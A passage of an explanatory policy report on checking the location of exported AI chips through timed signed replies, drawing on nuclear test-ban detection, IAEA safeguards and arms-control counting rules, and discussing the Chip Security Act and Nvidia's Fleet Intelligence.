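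The timing of seismic waves was one of the clearest pieces of evidence. An earthquake or explosion sends out fast pressure waves and slower shear waves, so the gap between their arrivals grows with distance. Richards and Kim (1997), in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, point out that the gap at a station in northern Finland was about eight seconds longer for the new event than for a Soviet nuclear test on Novaya Zemlya in 1990. The station was 1,048 kilometres from the 1990 test and 1,127 kilometres from the new event.

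This resembles a timing check on a chip, but it gives a distance and not just a maximum, because nobody can delay a shear wave the way a chip's holder can delay a reply.

The event's position ruled out the test site, but its cause was harder to establish. Richards and Kim concluded that it was an earthquake. The sea at that position is about 400 metres deep, and they thought a nuclear test there would not be credible without other evidence, such as radioactive traces or a huge drilling operation. They also found that the pressure waves were weak compared with the shear waves, which is typical of earthquakes, and noted a smaller tremor nearby about four hours later. Ringdal and colleagues found no evidence of an explosion and agreed that the offshore position suggested an earthquake, but they considered the wave comparison inconclusive and reached no firm conclusion about the cause.

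The US government took longer, needing more than two months to rule out a test, according to Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997). On 4 November the director of the CIA announced that the event was "almost certainly" not nuclear, although experts could not say whether it was an earthquake or some other explosion. The Acronym Institute's *US Accepts 'Seismic Event' Was Not Russian Test* reports that the CIA believed Russia had carried out experiments related to nuclear weapons at the test site in the month of the event. That belief, which did not come from the seismic records, was likely one reason for the suspicion.

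Richards and Kim argued that US agencies were to blame because they had no proper forum for weighing technical evidence and explaining it to policymakers. An office that received location readings from AI chips could have the same problem. Its landmarks might show within milliseconds that a chip was not in China, while officials with other reasons to distrust the owner argued for months about what the chip was doing.

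The evidence is much weaker in a more recent dispute. In February 2026 the United States accused China of testing a nuclear weapon near its Lop Nur test site on 22 June 2020, which China denies. A US official quoted in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* put the event's magnitude at 2.75. The CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, and published a position for each. But it said they were far too small to determine their cause with confidence from this data alone. The network can reliably identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Ben Dando of NORSAR told NPR (2026) that the waves were consistent with an explosion, but that a weak signal from a single station could neither confirm nor rule out a test.

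Inspectors cannot visit because the treaty is not in force. Even if it were, a single inspection area could not contain both published positions, because they are about 59 kilometres apart.

### Nuclear safeguards

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, a system of checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare the operator's accounts with what they count, weigh and sample. They also seal containers and install cameras to tell whether anyone has moved material between visits.

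The central calculation is a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 180. It should have 520 kilograms left. If inspectors measure 517, then 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. If the measurements could be off by 5 kilograms, the difference may be just measurement error. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough that someone might be able to make a bomb, so the uncertainty matters a good deal at a large plant.

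Chips would be easier to account for because they come in whole units. If a data centre should have 1,150 chips and inspectors find 1,128, 22 are missing.

A balance can only test what a state has declared, which is why inspections failed to detect Iraq's secret work on enriching uranium. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They checked the declared reactor fuel and found it in order. Meanwhile, the enrichment work was going on partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha and partly at sites Iraq had never declared. The IAEA could in principle ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used this power to look for undeclared activities and had little information about where to look.

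The programme came to light after the Gulf War of 1991, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access. In June of that year an inspection team photographed lorries carrying away large enrichment magnets, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In July the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement. The Board consists of member states, so governments made the finding using facts supplied by inspectors, as with the test ban.

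The IAEA then changed its system. In 1992 the Board confirmed that inspectors could demand access to undeclared sites, and it required states to provide the designs of new plants much earlier. The agency also began wiping surfaces to collect tiny particles, which can reveal enrichment from years before. The Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997, requires states to declare much more, including research, mines and every building on a nuclear site. It also gives inspectors access to more places, usually with 24 hours' notice. The protocol is voluntary, and more than 140 states have accepted it.

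Measurement can also expose a false declaration directly. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The composition of the IAEA's samples pointed to several operations over some years. When North Korea refused a special inspection the next year, the IAEA's Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement.

The IAEA now words its findings according to what it could check. For a state with an Additional Protocol, it can conclude, after looking for signs of undeclared activity, that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For a state with only the older type of agreement, it limits the conclusion to *declared* material.

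Export officials could adopt the same distinction. If all 1,000 chips an operator has declared in Johor reply promptly to a landmark in Singapore, officials can conclude that those chips are not in China. This doesn't show that the operator has no other chips, because a chip missing from the register would never receive a challenge.

In many cases there is no current declaration to check. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS's licence and export records show how many chips a company has received over time, but not how many are on a site now. The general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, although BIS requires these logs and twice-yearly reports from data centres it has approved in advance under a special programme. Extending these requirements to other large buyers would give inspectors records to compare with serial numbers and timed replies.

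### Agreeing in advance what an observation will count as

Sometimes two governments cannot measure what they care about, so they agree that something visible will count in its place. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. Inspectors could check the number of warheads on a missile, but this did not work for bombers, because neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons on its aircraft. The treaty therefore counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead (Article III, in NTI's *New START Treaty*).

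New START counted each bomber as one warhead, so a fleet of 40 would have added 40 to the total. Each bomber can carry 16 to 20 nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, so the same fleet could carry between 640 and 800. An earlier Arms Control Association article calls this way of counting "somewhat arbitrary", but the rule let anyone who could count the bombers calculate their legal total.

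The computing threshold in the November 2026 export rule works similarly. An official who knows the number and model of chips a customer has access to can apply it without measuring what the chips do.

Under New START, a missile's location could also be enough to establish a breach, whatever its owner intended. The treaty allowed launchers only at certain kinds of sites, such as missile bases, repair facilities and test ranges, and a missile could spend no more than 30 days in transit between facilities. The two sides exchanged lists of their weapons and sites, and inspectors visited to confirm "the accuracy of declared data".

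New START tracked individual weapons with unique identifiers, an idea from the earlier START treaty of 1991. The US State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* defines one as a "non-repeating alpha-numeric production number" that the owner applies to a missile. Some identifiers were hard to read with the missile in place. The US Department of Defense's *New START BCC Plenary Statements (from BCC VI)* (2013) records that the two sides discussed copying the number of a submarine's missile onto the tube that held it. The copied number would be useful only if it matched the number on the missile inside.

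Chips also have serial numbers, and labels on servers raise the same problem. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, the replicas carried genuine-looking serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check labels for tampering and test whether the equipment works. A signed reply from the chip would be harder to fake than a sticker.

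SALT II relied more on appearance, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to verify it mainly with their own satellites and other equipment, without inspections. Some types of aircraft served both as bombers and in other roles. Under the agreed statements in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), an aircraft of a heavy bomber type was exempt from the limits only if it had "functionally related observable differences". These had to be visible from outside and show that the aircraft could not do a heavy bomber's job, so a lack of bomb-bay doors would count but a different coat of paint would not. The Soviet Union promised to give 31 Myasishchev tanker aircraft such differences within six months after the treaty entered into force.

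When the two sides could not see differences between launchers, they counted the whole group the same way. If one launcher of a type had launched a missile with several independently aimed warheads, all launchers of that type counted as launchers for such missiles. In the Derazhnya and Pervomaysk areas of Soviet Ukraine, silos for single-warhead and multiple-warhead missiles looked alike, so the two sides agreed to count them all as multiple-warhead launchers. This probably overstated the number of such launchers, but it avoided arguments about individual silos.

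SALT II used distances to settle some legal questions, which a timing check cannot do under current export rules. It defined an intercontinental missile launcher by a range of more than 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. A single test flight beyond 600 kilometres put a whole type of cruise missile in the longer-range category. Distances could decide these questions because the two governments had written them into the treaty, and some people now propose doing the same for chip licences.

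Neither agreement is binding today. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the US Senate never approved SALT II after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the Soviet Union never ratified it, but both sides kept to its terms until 1986. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in late September the Kremlin said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday".

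### Applying the rules to chips

Treaties like New START dealt with small numbers of large objects. Each side could have up to 800 launchers and heavy bombers, and could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. The data centre in Jakarta alone held about 2,300 Blackwell chips. Satellites can find the largest data centres, but they cannot count the chips inside, and a person can carry a chip out of the building in a bag. Visible differences of the kind used in SALT II are therefore little help. Nvidia has sold less powerful versions of its chips for the Chinese market, but an inspector would have to run a test to confirm the difference.

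Automatic checks are more practical than site visits for large numbers of chips. A landmark can challenge thousands of chips a day, and the officials who run it could reserve inspectors for sites where chips fail to respond.

A ban on concealment would also work well for chips. Under both SALT II and New START, each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and other monitoring equipment, or to use concealment measures that impeded verification. A government could similarly make it an offence to delay or block a chip's replies on purpose, though investigators would still have to distinguish deliberate delay from network congestion. SALT II also had a standing commission where the two sides could discuss ambiguous cases (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*). The operator of a data centre that failed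 a timing check would need a similar way to explain the result.

Private ownership makes access more difficult. Governments owned the bombers and missiles and could agree to open their own bases. Companies own most data centres, and they may have promised to protect their customers' secrets. The test ban treaty partly addresses this by letting an inspected state take account of its constitutional duties on property rights and searches when it gives inspectors access. If the state restricts access on those grounds, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way.

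US chip controls also lack the mutual consent behind these treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union each accepted limits and checks in return for the other doing the same. Malaysia has not agreed to let BIS inspect data centres there at will, and China has no reason to help enforce rules intended to keep chips away from it. BIS also writes the rules, gathers much of the evidence and decides whether to impose civil penalties. Under the test ban, separate bodies would take the measurements and judge compliance.

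Remote rental has no close equivalent in these treaties. A bomber's crew has to be on board, so its location is evidence of who is using it. New START banned transfers of the weapons to other countries, but it did not need a rule about foreign customers using them remotely. A rule like that for chips would have to rely on customer records. The IAEA's experience in Iraq suggests that inspectors would also need the right to look for customers the operator had left out of those records.

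## What supporters and critics expect of chip location checks

No government is known to have run a large-scale timing check on exported chips, so much of the debate relies on the judgment of researchers, companies and lawmakers. Many have studied the question closely, but most also have a stake in the answer.

### How experts rate the methods

Avellar and Grunewald compared ten verification methods that they think BIS, exporters or auditors could introduce within about a year. The table combines similar methods.

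| Method | What it checks | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | Location | High | Invasive |
| Random requests to send in a chip | Location | High | Relatively invasive |
| Timing check | Location | High | Not invasive |
| Video inspections and walkthroughs | Location | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Tracing export documents | Location | Low | Not invasive |
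| Customer identity checks, and audits of those checks | User | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of the computing supplied to each customer | Use | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Comparing declared use with a customer's line of business | Use | Low | Not invasive |

Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on judgment rather than tests. They considered three kinds of opponent: a well-funded organisation linked to a state, a company that buys through shell companies, and a broker set up to divert chips. "High" means all three would find the method difficult to evade. "Medium" means a sophisticated opponent could get around it, and "Low" means an opponent with moderate resources could defeat it alone.

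The "High" rating for the timing check seems generous if the opponent is state-linked. Avellar and Grunewald themselves warn that an opponent could delay replies, use fast private lines or take over a landmark. A bound calculated at the speed of light in a vacuum would still hold if the opponent used a private line, but whoever controlled a landmark could report false timings. Grunewald also works for IAPS, which published Brass and Aarne's proposal. That doesn't make the rating wrong, but it is a reason to want an independent test.

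The rating covers only how well the timing check detects a chip in the wrong place. Customer checks get a lower rating, but they can reveal a Chinese parent company, which the timing check cannot do.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year and that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million. The yearly landmark cost equals the price of between 10 and 51 servers, at the roughly $244,000 per server in Megaspeed's records. The estimates do not cover the staff who would follow up failed checks. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as short of money and dependent on outdated technology.

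### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the U.S. House version of the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025. As first introduced, the bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. Licence holders would also have had to report credible information that a chip was in a different place from the one in their application, had gone to a different user, or had been the target of tampering. The chip itself would have helped to check only its location, not who was using it.

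The U.S. House of Representatives' July draft of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) extended the deadline to a year and listed several ways to comply, including the timing check, periodic audits at the approved site, and a US company's certification that it could account for all its chips and still controlled them.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems with the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), requires a way to verify whether a chip has been "illegally diverted to destinations of concern". This is a narrower task than determining where the chip is, and timing checks are much better suited to it.

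Huizenga kept that test in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which he offered for the House defence bill in June. It defines a destination of concern as any country under a US arms embargo, plus any others the Secretary of Commerce chooses. Both China and Myanmar are on the embargo list, and Myanmar's border is roughly 150 kilometres from Bangkok. A landmark in Bangkok could rule out China if the chip replied within about 5.5 milliseconds, but ruling out Myanmar would require a reply within 1 millisecond.

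The June text would also let the department require a report whenever a security mechanism still fails, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip is not in a destination of concern. Under such a rule, someone would have to explain even a slow or missing reply.

The Chip Security Act's best route into law is the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported in July that the Senate version would include the Chip Security Act, along with the AI Overwatch Act, on chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment.

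Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for these measures on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the bills needed to join the defence package. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not yet released the final text, and the Chip Security Act was not law.

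### The supporters' case

Supporters mainly want to stop chips from reaching China. *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), a statement from the advocacy group FDD Action, argues that the Chinese Communist Party has repeatedly smuggled or diverted advanced US chips to power Chinese companies' AI models. A prompt signed reply addresses that worry by showing that a chip isn't in China, and an official doesn't need to know which side of the Johor Strait it is on.

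Some supporters expect more than this. Faisal reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren wants exported chips "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". A timing check often cannot identify the country, so the bill's wording is more realistic.

Supporters also point out that a check can be useful even if it can be evaded. Avellar and Grunewald argue that it only has to make cheating more expensive. Suppose a smuggler has 1,000 chips in Shenzhen that should be in Johor. Without the check, false papers and some convincing replicas might be enough to hide this. If every chip must send a signed reply to a landmark in Singapore, the smuggler also has to copy 1,000 secret keys, take over the landmark or explain why 1,000 chips have stopped replying. This argument is strong, although nobody has measured how many smugglers would give up.

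The check could also benefit honest buyers. Since May 2025 the bill has suggested that better security could allow the United States to relax some export rules, and the early versions mention faster and larger shipments to partner countries. That would give data centres a reason to cooperate, and the landmarks depend on cooperation because an owner can block their messages.

### The objections and the replies

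The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which retells a report in MIT Technology Review. The association can draw on its members' engineering knowledge, but those members would have to pay for compliance.

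Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, gives a different account of Nvidia's view. He says company representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. The account relies on Foster's memory of private conversations, and he wants the bill to pass.

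Nvidia's own actions are better evidence that the bill's requirements are feasible. Developers have built a prototype of the timing check for the H100, and Nvidia's location software is now in use. It is still fair to call the check "untested" against someone trying to defeat it, or close to a border.

Critics also object that a system that lets outsiders query a chip could give attackers a way in, and that foreign customers may suspect it does more than its makers admit. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chips, noting that US lawmakers had called for tracking features. A few days later David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote in a company blog post that Nvidia's chips had no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them.

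Supporters can reply that a timing check does not need access to a customer's data. The June text also states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, geofencing (disabling a chip outside a permitted area) or physical changes to hardware. But that clause does not forbid the Secretary from requiring them, and the text leaves the Secretary's other enforcement powers intact. Foster has said he will propose a stricter law next year, under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate and a system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. A customer who fears that location checks are a step towards remote control could reasonably point to that plan.

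Critics also object that a location check does nothing about rented computing. Hendrix records that Scott, in his opening statement at the December hearing, listed smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access as ways around the controls. A timing check can catch smuggling. It helps with intermediaries only if they send chips to a forbidden country, and it does not help with remote access.

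Supporters reply that other laws can deal with renting. The November 2026 rule already restricts it, and the AI Overwatch Act contains language on remote access. This is a good defence of the check as one tool among several. But if smuggling became harder, Chinese companies would have more reason to rent, so catching smuggled chips might reduce China's access to computing by less than those chips would have provided.

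Rehman supports the aim of the Chip Security Act but thinks the bill is too weak. It requires "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice, so an operator could remove evidence beforehand. The act could also take effect without any timing checks, because the Commerce Department could choose audits instead. Rehman has no legal training and describes the post as not deeply researched, but the bill's text supports both points. However, the bill would not stop the department from requiring surprise visits.

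Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing condemned the plan to add the three bills to the defence package. Beijing objects to the whole effort, so making the location checks more accurate would not address its objection.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025 and made it generally available for free in May 2026. It monitors the health of large groups of GPUs and validates their integrity, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). Stanciuc writes in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (2026) that customers can also use it to prove the identity and location of their chips, and that the records feed into BIS audits. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia's location technology estimates where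 a chip is from communication delays with Nvidia's servers.

Nvidia says that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. This deployment is far larger than any published experiment, though the first cluster at Colossus 2 alone has about 110,000 GPUs. The figure does not show how often the tool would detect a chip that someone had moved and was trying to hide.

Until November 2026, customers could choose not to use Nvidia's tool for locating chips. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that the tool would become mandatory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are cloud companies that rent out GPUs, as Megaspeed does. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) describes the purpose as verifying products for BIS audits. Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

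The requirement closes a gap, because smugglers were unlikely to volunteer. It still leaves out overseas companies that buy chips for their own use, and a front company could claim to be one. Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, since it profits from selling the chips it checks. BIS could reduce this problem by running some landmarks itself or auditing the raw timings.

Fleet Intelligence can give an export official a chip's identity and approximate location, but not the names of the neocloud's customers. Nvidia says it is applying the remote-access rule worldwide, which would require it to look at customers as well.

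### Linking a timed reply to the law

Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS keep a central registry of chip serial numbers and owners. The June text would allow the Commerce Department to keep a similar record that includes each chip's location and current end user, and to demand the necessary information from anyone involved in the chips' sale or export. A registry supplies the declared owner, user and site, so officials know whom to ask if a chip fails a timing check.

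The registry would become outdated if an owner sold a server without moving it and told nobody. BIS could make it an offence not to report a sale. An investigator who found the sales contract would then need to prove only that nobody had reported the sale, not that the sale had required a licence. Resales between foreign companies would be the hardest to record.

Extra landmarks near risky borders would only make the location estimate more precise, for example by helping to distinguish a chip in Thailand from one in Myanmar.

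Avellar and Grunewald suggest following up on a suspicious timing result with a video inspection or a visit. An inspector who finds the chip and reads its serial number learns which building it is in and who appears to possess it.

BIS could instead ask the owner to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. If 5% of the chips were missing, a request for 50 would include at least one missing chip about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95^50). However, a courier could fly a chip from Hong Kong to Singapore well within the deadline. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest requiring an established shipping company, which would make it harder to send the chip from the wrong country. A chip that arrives on time was probably in the right country, though it may have a new owner.

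Customer audits come closest to establishing the facts that the remote-access rule depends on. If company records are complete, an exporter can trace a buyer's shareholders to its ultimate parent before a sale. Whether many transactions need a licence depends on that parent. Avellar and Grunewald note that this check cannot monitor a customer afterwards, so someone would have to repeat it to catch a later takeover.

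A data centre's own records can show how much computing each customer receives. Avellar and Grunewald, who were writing before the November rule, suggest calculating

total operations = peak operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds × number of chips

This total would not be enough to apply the rule. Suppose one customer uses 700 H100s at 80% of their capacity for 30 days, and another uses 1,400 at 40%. Both perform about 1.4 × 10^24 operations. But the rule counts the capacity available to a customer, so the first customer is below the threshold, at about 11 million TPP, and the second is well above it, at about 22 million. An auditor would have to check how many chips the operator had allocated and whether the customer had rented more in linked data centres.

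BIS could also write a maximum distance into an export licence. For example, a licence for a data centre near Kuala Lumpur might require every chip to send a signed reply to a named landmark in the city centre within 1.7 milliseconds. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal can make that round trip only if the chip is within 255 kilometres, which excludes Singapore and Thailand as well as China. Breaking a licence condition violates the export rules, so the measurement would settle a legal question directly, much as counting bombers did under New START.

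Honest operators would have to be able to meet the limit. A chip 30 kilometres from the landmark, connected by 60 kilometres of fibre, would need 0.6 milliseconds for the round trip, so it would just pass if it took 1 millisecond to sign its reply. A chip that took 2 milliseconds to sign would fail even in the same building as the landmark. To allow for congestion, the licence might count only the fastest of many attempts over a week and make repeated failure grounds for an inspection.

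This condition would not rule out the nearest part of Sumatra, and the licence would need separate conditions on reporting sales and checking customers. BIS can attach conditions only where a licence is required. A neighbouring US-owned data centre might be exempt from needing one for the same chips, but BIS could add timed replies to the reporting that the exemption already requires.
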